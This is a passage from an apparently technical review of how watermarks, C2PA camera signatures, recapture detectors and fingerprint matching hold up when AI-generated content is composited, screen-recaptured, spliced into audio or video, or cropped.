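Several later experiments support the finding that marks from different methods can share a picture, at least in easy conditions. *Made to Measure* (2026) combined VINE, TrustMark and VideoSeal on 100 pictures in every order, and each mark stayed detectable in every case, though nobody edited the pictures afterwards. Abud and colleagues found that marks built into a generator are almost unaffected by marks added later. Even Stable Signature survived a second mark from the encoder whose decoder it shares. In *Learning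 to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), however, the built-in mark of one of the two generators lost 7 to 8 percentage points of bit accuracy whenever a second mark was added.

How well a watermark survives under a second one also depends on the second one's strength. *Signpost Watermarking* (Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse, 2026) tested overlaid watermarks on 1,000 pictures. MaskWM and PixelSeal kept at least 99% of their bits under any overlay when nothing else had changed the picture. TrustMark dropped from 99.6% to 93.2% under MaskWM and to 72.3% under another watermark, ZOETROPE.

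### Which decoder should a checker try?

A composite picture might have one company's watermark on a boat, another's on the sky and a third's on the whole image. Even if every mark survives, a checker may have to try each company's decoder in turn. Some decoders are unavailable because companies keep them secret to make attacks harder. Running the others is slow and, like searching many windows of a picture, makes false alarms more likely.

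Agarwal and colleagues at Adobe Research propose a shared "signpost", a faint extra watermark whose 32-bit payload identifies which company's decoder to use. Only the signpost would need a common standard, and a public list could match its numbers to watermarking methods. An earlier signpost, ZOETROPE, interfered with the TrustMark watermark. To avoid this, they trained the new signpost with other companies' encoders in the loop, so that it learned to place its signal where later marks would not disturb it. With ordinary distortions added, TrustMark kept 92.9% of its bits under the new signpost, compared with 68.7% under ZOETROPE and 94.1% with no signpost.

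The proposal fits a picture from one source better than a composite. The researchers accept that two signposts interfere with each other, but they argue that nobody would need to put two in one image. Yet if the boat and the sky came from different companies' generators that both followed the standard, pasting them together would put two signposts in one image. The signpost's decoder processes the whole frame and returns a single 32-bit string, so it could at best identify one of the two companies. If the editing program added its own signpost on export, the results for repeated marks suggest that it would erase both earlier ones. A signpost for composites would have to be a local watermark, which can give a different result for each region.

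## What survives a screenshot, a screen recording or a photo of a screen?

In the last step of the flood photograph example, a user records a phone screen and reposts the recording. Recapture does not copy any manifest in the original file, so only evidence in the displayed pixels can carry over. It can also add misleading evidence, because a camera that signs its output will sign a photograph of a screen like any other photograph.

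### Three ways to copy a screen

A screenshot is a nearly exact copy of the pixels sent to a device's display, but the app has already scaled the picture to fit its layout, and the screenshot includes the account name, buttons and comments around it. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 tall, a landscape picture in 4:3 format covers about a third of the area, so a whole-frame decoder runs into the inset problem. In the dilution model used earlier, it would read about 91 of 100 bits correctly even with perfect alignment, and alignment will rarely be perfect. Cropping out the interface first solves most of this. A person can do that easily, but it is harder for a platform that checks millions of uploads.

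A screen recording copies the display many times a second and compresses the frames as video. Codecs use few bits for faint texture, where watermarks tend to sit, and scrolling may push part of the picture off the screen. But a recording also contains many copies of the picture. If a decoder read each bit correctly 90% of the time in every frame, with independent errors, a majority vote over five frames would raise this to 99%. Frames from one recording share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

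Photographing a screen usually does more damage. The display's pixel grid interferes with the camera sensor's grid and produces wavy bands called moiré. Glare hides some areas, the sensor adds noise, and the phone sharpens and compresses the result. Perspective also displaces the watermark. If a phone is 30 cm from a picture 10 cm wide and 30° off to one side, the nearer edge appears about 18% taller than the farther one. In a square picture 512 pixels wide, that moves the corners by roughly 20 pixels, about as much as the 5° rotation that misaligns a decoder without synchronisation. Photographing a print causes the same perspective problem, but ink and paper texture replace the moiré.

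### Watermarks built for cameras

StegaStamp (2020) learned to survive being photographed by training on software simulations of physical capture. PIMoG (2022) simulated the perspective, lighting, moiré and noise of a photographed screen. Much of the later work aims to help owners of confidential or copyrighted pictures trace leaks and copies made by photographing a screen.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion-Resistant Image-Agnostic Watermarking for Multi-Screen Shooting*, tested five such watermarks with 100-bit payloads. They displayed 100 pictures on a laptop and photographed them with an iPhone 12 on a tripod, from 20 to 40 cm away and at angles of 20° to 40°. All five watermarks, including StegaStamp and PIMoG, had a bit accuracy between 98.4% and 100% at every setting.

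At 98.4% bit accuracy, detection is easy, but if errors are independent, a decoder would recover the complete payload only 20% of the time. At 99.85%, it would succeed 86% of the time. A soft binding needs the complete identifier to find a manifest on a server, so it would need error correction even under these favourable conditions.

*Sim-to-Real* (2025), which introduced the S2R watermark, and *NiMark* (2026) mostly report more errors for the same methods. The table gives the share of wrong bits at a distance of 30 cm.

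| Watermark | *Sim-to-Real* | *NiMark* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 4.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| PIMoG | 3.3% | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| S2R | 2.0% | 3.5% | Not tested |

PIMoG made fewer errors than StegaStamp in one paper and several times as many in the other two. Differences in the strength of the marks probably explain part of this disagreement. StegaStamp's mark had a PSNR of 27.2 decibels in the test by Chen and colleagues and 33.1 in *NiMark*, so its pixel changes were about twice as large in Chen and colleagues' test, where it did better. The stronger mark left visible flaws in smooth areas. The phones and screens also differed, and some older marks are sensitive to angle. SRWSS, another mark tested in *NiMark*, had 12% wrong bits with the phone facing the screen and 23% at 30°.

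NiMark itself got under 1% of the bits wrong in both positions without changing the picture. It is a zero-watermark, so software computes stable features from the picture and separately stores the information linking them to a message. *TIACam* (2026) takes the same approach. Its developers photographed more than 300 pictures using various monitors and phones, and the software got 99% of the bits right for 30-bit messages and 98% for 100-bit ones. In tests that included uncontrolled distortions and changes to the content, it got 97.4% and 95.2% right. As with a fingerprint, though, somebody has to register each picture in advance.

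These are research methods applied to still pictures. None of the four comparisons includes SynthID, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well the marks in commercial generators would survive. The tests also favour close, careful shots, whereas people often photograph only part of a screen. Two newer designs address this. FPSMark spreads its message across several regions, and RoPaSS uses symmetrical patterns to recover the alignment.

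The boat's mark would be much harder to recover, because it covers only 15% of the picture. MaskWM, the strongest local watermark in the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, became unreadable after compression, a crop and a drop in brightness. Photographing a screen could easily do as much damage.

### A valid signature on a photographed screen

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures with C2PA, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Suppose someone displays the finished flood photograph on a good monitor and photographs it with such a camera. The new manifest describes a picture captured by a device, and its hash matches the file, so every check passes. The manifest is accurate, because a camera did capture the picture, but it lists no ingredients, so the record of the AI-made boat is gone. If the flood happened a year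 ago, a trusted timestamp will still give today's date, because that is when the camera took the new picture.

Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2026), in *Scoop*, define a full recapture as one in which everything in the frame comes from a display or a print. In a partial recapture, real and displayed material appear together, for example when a person stands in front of a television showing a different place. A partial recapture is a composite made in front of the lens. Because no editing took place, there is no region to mark in the camera's manifest.

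People are poor at telling recaptured photographs from originals. Liu and colleagues showed 43 adults eight of each, and the participants sorted them correctly 50.15% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Most said they had no confidence in their answers.

Platforms have begun to show capture records to viewers. YouTube puts "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when the file has suitable C2PA metadata and nobody has edited the sound or picture. On its help page, YouTube acknowledges that someone could film a screen showing synthetic content, which it calls "air-gapping". It leaves detection of this to camera makers and warns that the quality of their measures "may vary in the near term".

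### False capture records without a screen

Two incidents show that an attacker may not need a screen. The first is the Nikon Z6 III fault described earlier, in signing firmware that Nikon released on 27 August 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) traces the fault to the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Adam Horshack had the camera sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image, without the moiré or blur of a photographed screen.

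Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September, suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate the certificates it had already issued. The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Validators did not check for invalidation by default, but Horshack's pictures correctly failed when he forced the check. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check the default, and said Nikon had done everything it could.

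The other incident involved Google's Pixel phones. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, announced that the Pixel Camera app had achieved Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA's certification programme defined. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-made image that passed as an unedited Pixel photograph, and a video that YouTube labelled "Captured with a camera" although no camera had filmed it. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, he explains that the signing key never leaves a protected chip, but someone who gains full control of the phone's operating system can ask the chip to sign any file. The phone may still look uncompromised to the servers that issue its certificates.

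Buchanan says he told the companies involved at least 90 days before he published. On the day of publication, Google appeared to remove the label from his video, and he replaced the link with one to another forged video. A Samsung security update had blocked one of his methods on its phones, although he thinks the timing was a coincidence. He expects makers to fix the software flaws eventually but argues they cannot realistically patch most of the hardware weaknesses in phones people already own.

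Young and colleagues had warned in January that a conventional offline camera could not give high-confidence results. They recommended secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that work separately from the main operating system, and certificates that reflect how secure a device is. Buchanan's forgeries make the second recommendation harder to carry out, because a rating describes a product's design, while a checker needs to know whether somebody has taken over a particular phone.

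Apple introduced an optional Reference Image mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. In this mode, the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before the operating system receives them, so software on the phone cannot substitute another picture. Two signed timestamps show the earliest and latest time the picture could have been taken, and Apple can revoke a fraudulent picture without revealing who took it (Apple, 2026). In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls the approach the most reliable yet for showing what a camera captured.

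A photographed screen would still pass this test, since the sensor did receive that light. Apple runs a separate AI analysis of the raw data and can revoke every picture from a sensor whose output deviates from what its hardware should produce. According to Gregory, Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this analysis looks for photographed screens. Before the launch, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control of both hardware and software might make photographing a screen the easiest attack left.

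### Can a camera tell a screen from a scene?

The most direct defence is to measure depth, because a real street has near and far objects while a monitor showing a street is flat. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records 3D depth information with signed pictures and video for this purpose. Sony says it can distinguish a real object from a photograph of an image, but its description gives no error rates.

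*Scoop* detects photos of screens by comparing two depth maps, since a flat surface could also be a wall. A sensor on the phone measures real distances by timing reflected light, and the camera stores the result in the signed record. When someone opens the picture, an AI model estimates how deep the scene looks. A wall is flat in both maps, but a television showing a street is flat only in the measured one. The software highlights that region, even if the screen fills only part of the picture.

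Liu and colleagues tested the system on 122 scenes, 78 of them recaptures made with televisions, a projector, prints and life-size cardboard figures. The table lists their results alongside those of two other detectors, each tested on its own pictures.

| Method | Evidence | Recaptures caught | Genuine pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoop, iPhone 14 Pro | Measured and apparent depth | 94.8% | Reported as 0.02% |
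| Scoop, Galaxy S20 Plus | Measured and apparent depth | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) | Moiré, grid patterns, uneven edge sharpness | 99.1% | 1.8% |
| *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (2026) | Depth from a dual-pixel sensor | 100% | 0% |

The iPhone's false alarm rate of 0.02% is probably a mistake. One false alarm among 44 ordinary scenes would be 2.3%, so the figure is more likely a proportion of 0.02, or 2%. The gap between the phones is still real. Reflections disturb the way the Samsung's sensor measures distance, and it struggled with glossy screens.

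If 100 out of 10,000 signed photographs were recaptures, the detector in *Mitigating S-RAHA* would flag 99 of them and about 176 genuine photographs, so only 36% of its flags would be correct. For Scoop on the Galaxy, 4% would be correct. At these rates, it seems reasonable to warn people to look more closely, but not to reject a photographer's evidence automatically.

Moiré-based detectors are also weaker against better displays, which leave fewer traces. *Mitigating S-RAHA* acknowledges that near-perfect recaptures made with professional displays can evade detection, and that heavy processing can make a genuine picture look suspicious. Its training data came mainly from phone photos of screens showing phone pictures. *Chimera* produced fake pictures that, once recaptured with ordinary cameras, fooled both recapture detectors and deepfake detectors at a high rate.

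Depth checks have limits too. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* argues that methods pairing a camera with an infrared sensor have fundamental weaknesses, and phone depth sensors like those in Scoop generally use infrared light. It proposes using dual-pixel sensors, which many phones already have. Each pixel has two halves that capture the scene from slightly different positions, so the same sensor supplies both the picture and the depth. The perfect score in the table comes from the designers' own experiments, and there is little reason to expect it to hold against attackers who have studied the method. Scoop also does not cover 3D displays or custom 3D-printed models.

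Adding depth with Scoop made the iPhone's files about 27% larger. Checking one photograph took more than a minute on a desktop computer, although the software was a single-threaded prototype.

A platform can also look for a generator's watermark in pictures that carry a camera's signature, and this check needs no special camera. If the boat's watermark survived being photographed from the monitor, it would contradict the camera's record of an ordinary capture. Some conflicts would be innocent, such as a photograph of a living room with an AI-made film on the television. The check would find no conflict if the boat came from a generator that adds no watermark.

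## What happens when synthetic clips are cut into real audio or video?

A still image can be synthetic in only part of the frame. A recording can also be synthetic for only part of its length, or in only its audio or video track. Suppose the mayor of a flooded town gives a three-minute interview, and someone clones her voice and inserts three seconds in which she calls off the evacuation. The insert makes up less than 2% of the recording but reverses its meaning.

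### Why an average hides a short insert

AudioSeal, an audio watermark from Meta, has a detector that scores each moment of a recording between 0 and 1. By default it flags a file when the average score is above 0.5, according to *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024). If a three-minute interview contained three seconds of watermarked synthetic speech and the detector made no mistakes, the average would be 0.017, so the file would not be flagged.

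Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) benchmarked openly available tools in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* and report that no unmarked audio scored above 0.24 with AudioSeal. At that threshold, a three-minute file would still need 43 seconds of marked speech to be flagged.

The alternative is to test short windows separately, which adds false alarms, as it does when software searches a picture for an inset. Three minutes contain 60 separate three-second windows. At a false-positive rate of 1% per window, the software would flag something in 45% of genuine recordings. Keeping the rate at 1% for the whole recording requires a rate of about 1 in 6,000 per window.

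In a simple model, this trade-off is still worthwhile. Each second of sound gets a score that averages 0 if unmarked and 3 if marked, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. Every row of the table allows false alarms in 1% of genuine recordings.

| How the software tests the interview | Chance of finding the insert |
|---|---|
| One average over all 180 seconds | 5% |
| 60 separate windows, insert exactly fills one | 95% |
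| 60 separate windows, insert split evenly between two | 30% |
| 355 overlapping windows, starting half a second apart | At least 77% |

The third row shows why overlapping windows are useful, since editors don't align synthetic clips with a detector's grid. For an hour of audio, the detection rate in the second row falls only to 81%, while averaging over the whole file finds the insert 1.5% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm.

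WavMark, an older audio watermark, hides 32 bits in each second of audio. Its decoder slides along the recording in steps of 0.05 seconds, checking the first bits for a fixed pattern. A three-minute file has 3,581 such windows, so with a ten-bit pattern, an unmarked recording would produce about 3.5 chance matches on average. A 16-bit pattern would reduce that to about one match per 18 recordings, but would leave fewer bits for the payload.

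### Marks that software can read moment by moment

AudioSeal uses two neural networks. One adds a quiet signal to the speech, and the other detects whether the signal is present in each sample, 16,000 times a second. During training, software picks short stretches of each marked clip and replaces them with the original sound, silence or another recording, or leaves them unchanged. The detector therefore learns from clips that contain both marked and unmarked sound.

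AudioSeal's developers tested ten-second clips in which only a randomly placed stretch carried the watermark. When that stretch lasted one second, AudioSeal located it with an intersection over union of 0.99, compared with 0.35 for WavMark. Intersection over union is a better measure here than the share of samples labelled correctly, because a detector that never flagged anything would still label 90% of them correctly.

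AudioSeal is much weaker at identifying a source. Its 16-bit payload allows only 65,536 identifiers, and when Kazempourradi and colleagues drew identifiers at random for 200 recordings, two recordings got the same one. The payload is large enough to distinguish versions of a model but not the users of a large service.

*WaveVerify* (2025) trains a separate network to locate the mark and includes reversed and shuffled clips in its training. In its developers' own tests, it scored an intersection over union of 0.985 on unedited clips, against 0.895 for AudioSeal and 0.870 for WavMark. After a filter removed everything below 3,500 Hz, WaveVerify still scored 0.984, while the other two scored about 0.6. WavMark's 0.870 is far above the 0.35 it scored in AudioSeal's test, so WaveVerify's test was probably easier, perhaps because its marked stretches were longer.

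Other designs give each piece of a genuine recording its own identifier. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) divides speech into two-second chunks. It located every splice in a test, but all the edits in that test fell on chunk boundaries, which makes a perfect score almost automatic. Half a second inserted in the middle of a chunk would damage the whole chunk, and the software could not locate the edit more precisely than that. The mayor's three-second insert would also shift everything after it off the two-second grid, so the software would have to search for the new alignment.

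*Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (2026) describes a method that hides a heavily compressed copy of the speech inside the recording. If someone replaces a passage, software can use the copy to roughly reconstruct the original words, as long as enough of the recording is intact. The method stores the copy in the least significant bits of the audio, which ordinary compression easily destroys, so it suits archives better than social platforms.

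All of this assumes that a mark can still be read after someone cuts the recording, a question *AWARE* (2025) calls underexplored. *SoK* (2025), a survey that tested nine audio watermarks, found that cutting out sections made AudioSeal's payload unreadable, while WavMark, Timbre and audiowmark kept theirs. The survey attributes the resilience of marks such as Timbre and WavMark to repetition, but AudioSeal also repeats its message throughout a clip, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

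### Noise, speed changes and codecs

*Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested five neural watermarks on 200 marked and 200 unmarked five-second speech clips. The table shows the share of marked clips that each tool detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Change to the speech | Timbre | WavMark | AudioSeal | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
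| MP3 at 24 kbps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Simulated room echo | 100% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 83% |
| Noise 10 dB below the speech | 85% | 0% | 100% | 91% | 2% |
| Playback speed changed by up to 5% | 27% | 0% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Pitch shifted by up to one semitone | 17% | 0% | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec, at 24 kbps | 68% | 0% | 100% | 15% | 26% |
| FACodec, a neural speech codec, at 4.8 kbps | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 44% |
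| Faint added noise, then AI noise removal | 4% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

Every tool has at least one ordinary edit that defeats it. A 5% speed change is hard to hear, and people often make larger ones to fit a clip to a time limit. Detection results after speed changes are disputed. AudioSeal's developers report detecting 99% of clips played 25% faster, and *WaveVerify* measured 96% for AudioSeal at 0.8 times normal speed. The groups may have used different versions of the model or different ways of changing speed.

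The main finding is in the last two rows. All five watermarks are what O'Reilly and colleagues call post-hoc, meaning they add a faint signal to finished speech without altering its pitch, timing or pronunciation. Neural codecs compress speech far more than MP3 does by discarding details that listeners don't notice and generating plausible ones on playback, and the watermark is among the discarded details. Platforms that adopted these codecs could therefore remove watermarks by accident. The paper reports that low-bitrate codecs cut detection to near zero for every watermark. This slightly overstates its results, because detection of the Collaborative watermark stayed at 37% to 44% under three of those codecs. AI noise removal did cut detection to near zero for all five.

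A deployed detector would also do worse than these figures suggest, because O'Reilly and colleagues chose a new threshold for each edit, whereas a platform usually doesn't know which edits a file has been through. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) kept AudioSeal's threshold fixed and ran unmarked synthetic speech through EnCodec eight times. The detector then flagged 46% to 75% of it as marked, depending on which model had produced the speech. Eight passes is an extreme case, but it shows that a codec can cause false detections as well as erase marks.

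Newer designs improve on some of this, but with trade-offs. *CochlearMark* (Liu, Nikolic and Cernak, 2026) describes a mark based on a model of how the auditory nerve follows sound waves. It needs no training but carries no payload, and 87% of marked clips remained detectable after EnCodec at 24 kbps, but only 20% did at 6 kbps. In the same tests, one tool removed all five marks in the comparison by speeding clips up by 8%, raising the pitch by two semitones, narrowing the frequency range and recompressing the result. The mark in *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) survives AI resynthesis and changes in pitch or speed better than earlier marks, but it scored 3.03 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, compared with 4.37 for AudioSeal.

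### Background music and loudspeakers

A watermark can survive added sound much louder than itself. AudioSeal's watermark is about 26 dB quieter than the speech, so noise 10 dB below the speech has roughly six times the watermark's amplitude. O'Reilly and colleagues still detected the watermark in every clip at that noise level. With noise as loud as the speech, they detected it in 85% of clips, compared with at most 10% for the other four tools.

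Music and other voices are less predictable than steady noise. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 20 audio edits, including mixing in music at a tenth of the recording's power and at equal power. Across all 20 edits, AudioSeal identified fewer copies than fingerprints did, partly because the researchers counted a success only if all 16 bits were correct.

Playing sound through a loudspeaker and re-recording it damages watermarks more than simulated echo suggests. In *SoK*, researchers played marked clips on a laptop and re-recorded them from 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres away. At 0.5 metres, WavMark and Timbre stayed readable, while most of the others fell to about 50% bit accuracy. At the longer distances, most marks were unreadable. Changing the microphone or speaker made little difference, but many marks had already failed by then. The researchers used only five clips per watermark, too few to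 show small differences between them. If someone used a phone to record the mayor's interview from a radio across the room, the mark in the cloned voice would probably be lost.

As with pictures, a checker also has to know which mark to look for. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a general detector on six audio watermarking methods and tested it on three others, in languages or accents outside its training data. It found only 9% of the marked clips in one test and 31% in the other. Sharing the companies' decoders therefore looks more promising than training one detector to recognise every mark.

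### How a video carries its mark

Most video watermarks start as image watermarks. Computing a new mark for every frame is slow, and marking only some frames leaves the watermark vulnerable to compression and cutting. Meta's *Video Seal* (2024) computes the mark for one frame and copies it onto the next few, which can leave a faint shadow when objects move. *Pixel Seal* averages part of its network's internal description of the scene over four neighbouring frames but still fits the final mark to each frame.

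In both designs, every frame carries the full payload, and the decoder averages its readings over the clip. Trimming a video or halving its frame rate should do little harm, because the remaining frames still carry the full payload. Inserting the clip into a longer video is worse, because the average then includes unmarked frames, so the software needs to test windows of time, as it does for audio.

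Meta's researchers tested both marks on the first three seconds of 121 generated videos and 96 videos from the SA-V collection. The table shows average bit accuracy for the 256-bit payload.

| Change to the video | Video Seal 1.0, generated | Pixel Seal, generated | Video Seal 1.0, SA-V | Pixel Seal, SA-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression | 89% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
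| Geometric changes, such as cropping | 88% | 97% | 87% | 98% |
| Crop, compression and brightness change together | 63% | 70% | 59% | 68% |

Pixel Seal withstands cropping better than Video Seal does, but it withstands compression no better. In the last row, Pixel Seal's average is just above the roughly 65% of bits (167 of 256) that a checker needs to confirm an expected payload with a one-in-a-million chance of error, and Video Seal's is below it. On still images, with JPEG in place of video compression, Pixel Seal kept more than 90% of its bits after the same combination of edits. Video compression is therefore a large part of the problem, and nearly every upload compresses the video again.

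Reframing video for phones may damage a watermark more than these crops do. Turning a widescreen video into a vertical one of the same height keeps about 32% of the picture. When Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped still pictures to 25% of their area, the bit accuracy of Video Seal's payload fell to 50.3%.

Making a watermark survive cropping can also make it less able to survive a change of frame rate. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) describes a mark that stayed readable on all three test clips after conversion from 30 to 24 frames per second, but decoding was at or near chance after cropping. A variant that ties its pattern to exact frame positions survived a crop to 90% on all three clips and to 80% on two, but was unreadable after the same frame-rate conversion.

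Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the widest test of edits that combine sources. Their 24 video changes include adding a caption or logo, reducing the frame rate to 15 frames per second, playing the clip at 1.25 times normal speed, placing it at half size over another clip, and inserting a 2.5-second excerpt into five seconds of another video. Across all 24, checking for the expected Video Seal payload identified more copies than fingerprints did. That check assumes a known payload, so tracing an unknown clip would be harder. The researchers also found that watermark bits could change between two kinds of computer because the machines converted the video's colours differently.

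Both comparisons cover only publicly available tools, so they leave out Google's SynthID. Google's tests, described earlier, covered only still images, so they don't show how much of the watermark survives video compression.

### When picture and sound have different origins

Suppose the mayor's interview is a video, and the forger keeps the genuine footage but replaces her voice throughout. A watermark check on the picture would find no AI mark, so a platform relying on it would treat the video as ordinary footage. Only a check on the sound could find the voice generator's mark. Of the tests above, those of AudioSeal, WaveVerify and the tools compared by O'Reilly and colleagues cover only sound, and those of Video Seal and Pixel Seal cover only the picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested both media, but with separate collections.

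Some generators watermark both the audio and the video. *Seamless Interaction* (Meta, 2025) describes models that produce talking, gesturing figures, with AudioSeal in the audio and Video Seal in the video. If somebody dubbed a genuine voice over such a clip, the video track would test positive and the audio track negative. A single label for the whole file wouldn't show which track was synthetic, so a platform would need to report each one separately.

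Even a separate result for the soundtrack can mislead, because sounds in a mix overlap. If a news editor puts AI-generated music under the mayor's genuine voice, AudioSeal's map could show a mark from start to finish. The map shows when a mark is present but not which sound carries it. Checking the voice and the music before mixing would avoid this. Separating them afterwards would too, but separation software is another AI process that may erase the mark.

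A publisher can also use one track to protect the other. *Cross-Modal Watermarking for Authentic Audio Recovery and Tamper Localization* (2025) hides the original sound in the video frames and leaves the soundtrack unchanged. If someone later clones the speaker's voice and adjusts the lips to match, software can recover the original speech from the picture and list where it differs from the soundtrack. *LAVA* (2026) marks both tracks and searches for small shifts or differences in tempo between them before comparing the evidence. Without that step, a soundtrack that slipped by a fraction of a second during editing could look like tampering. Like tamper-localising marks on pictures, both methods show that something changed but not whether AI changed it, and the publisher has to prepare the video in advance.

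### Finding an insert that carries no mark

If the forger's voice generator adds no watermark, a checker has to rely on an AI detector. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* tests one on speech from Voicebox, a Meta generator that can regenerate missing parts of a recording. The researchers removed 30%, 50% or 90% of the phonemes (individual speech sounds) from 2,000 clips of about five seconds, had Voicebox fill the gaps, and trained a classifier to spot the results.

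The classifier made no errors when the genuine clips were untouched recordings. The researchers then trained it using genuine clips that had been run through a vocoder, a program that rebuilds sound from a compact description, without changing the words.

| Share of the speech that Voicebox replaced | Partly synthetic clips caught | Genuine but reprocessed clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 19% |
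| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 90% | 94% | 11% |

The researchers conclude that the classifier had been reacting to the vocoder's traces, which Voicebox also leaves. A genuine interview might pick up similar traces if a podcast editor runs it through an AI sound-enhancement tool. Error rates also rise as the synthetic share falls, and the smallest synthetic share tested is 18 times that of the mayor's interview.

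If the interview were scanned in five-second pieces and the insert fell inside one of them, that piece would be 60% synthetic. But if a sound-enhancement tool had processed the whole interview and the classifier flagged genuine pieces at the 17% rate, about six of the 36 pieces would be false alarms, alongside the one real insert.

Scoring one verdict per clip also doesn't measure how well a tool locates a fake. A detector that flagged twelve seconds containing the insert would be right that the file contains synthetic speech, but its intersection over union would be only 0.25, and a listener would doubt nine seconds of the mayor's real words. A detector that labeled the whole interview genuine would be correct for 98.3% of its length but would miss the insert entirely.

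## Can fingerprint matching trace a reused fragment?

A checker who has the mayor's original interview can find the inserted seconds by comparing it with the edited copy, without a watermark or an AI detector. Usually, though, the checker doesn't know which original to look for. A fingerprint database can identify it if somebody registered the original and the edited copy still resembles it.

### From a picture to a short code

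The simplest picture fingerprints are soft hashes, also called perceptual hashes. A basic method shrinks the picture to a small grid and compares each cell's brightness with the average, writing 1 for brighter cells and 0 for darker ones. The 4-by-4 grids below show the street photograph before and after a crop that removes the top and left quarters of the frame.

```
Original (average 143)          Cropped (average 129)
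210 220 225 205   1 1 1 1       200 193 153  80   1 1 1 0
 90 200 190  80   0 1 1 0       167 160 127  67   1 1 0 0
 70 150 140  60   0 1 0 0       142 136 113  73   1 1 0 0
110 125 120 100   0 0 0 0       125 122 113 100   0 0 0 0
```

To compare two codes, software counts the bits that differ. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) gives the usual formula for codes of *k* bits:

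δ(*x*, *y*) = (1/*k*) Σ |hᵢ(*x*) − hᵢ(*y*)|

Two pictures match if δ is below a threshold, which we can suppose allows two differing bits out of 16. Darkening the whole photograph by a fifth also lowers the average by a fifth, so no bit changes. Mild compression might flip the bits for the cells at 140 and 150, which are close to the average, but no others. The crop changes four bits, so the match fails even though every remaining pixel comes from the original. The software stretches the cropped picture over the whole grid, so most cells now describe a different part of the street.

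Placing the photograph inside another picture changes the fingerprint more. If the photograph is shrunk to half its width and height and put in one corner, it fills only four of the 16 cells. The other 12 bits describe the surrounding picture and match the original only by chance, so about six of them would differ.

A 16-bit code is also too short for a real database, because an unrelated picture with random bits would pass the two-bit rule once in 478 comparisons, or about 209 times in a database of 100,000 pictures. PDQ, a soft hash from Meta, uses 256 bits but has the same weakness to changes in layout. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) lists cropping, rotation, mirroring and added borders among the edits that defeat both PDQ and PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash for finding known abuse images.

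Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image fingerprints against a registry of 98,985 product photographs. PDQ survived compression and resizing almost perfectly, but it never ranked the right original first after a crop that kept 70% of each side.

### Learned descriptors and matching of parts

Newer copy detectors use a neural network to turn a picture into a descriptor, a list of several hundred numbers. Training on heavily edited examples teaches the network to give copies of one picture similar descriptors and different pictures dissimilar ones. After the 70% crop, SSCD, a copy-detection network, found the original 98% of the time, and DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, found it 91% of the time.

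A descriptor still summarises the whole picture, so a small fragment contributes little to it. This was already the main difficulty in the public contest that Douze, Tolias and colleagues launched in 2021 and described in *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge*, which used a million reference images and edits modelled on social media. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hardest cases were severe crops and pictures hidden inside unrelated ones. The winning entries looked explicitly for overlays and, after the descriptor search, compared each candidate pair directly.

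That second step uses a matcher, a network that compares two pictures patch by patch. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one. During training, software tracks where each pixel of an original ends up in the edited copy to calculate how much any patch in one picture overlaps any patch in the other. The network learns to link patches in proportion to that overlap. In one example, its map outlined a squirrel that somebody had copied into a different scene.

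On the 2021 data, at a setting where 90% of reported matches were correct, this matcher found 83.9% of the copies and the same team's descriptor found 68.4%. Progress since the contest has been slow. On the final test set, the matcher's average precision, which rewards ranking true copies above false ones, was 85.6%, compared with 83.3% for the best 2021 entry.

Matching every pair of pictures in a large database would take too long, so a matcher normally checks only the candidates that a descriptor search has shortlisted. If the search misses a fragment, the matcher never checks it. In the tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the best descriptor found the original for 58% of pictures that had been pasted at half size onto another photograph, and for 18% of simulated screenshots. The best descriptor licensed for commercial use found 21% and 4%. None of the soft hashes found any of the originals.

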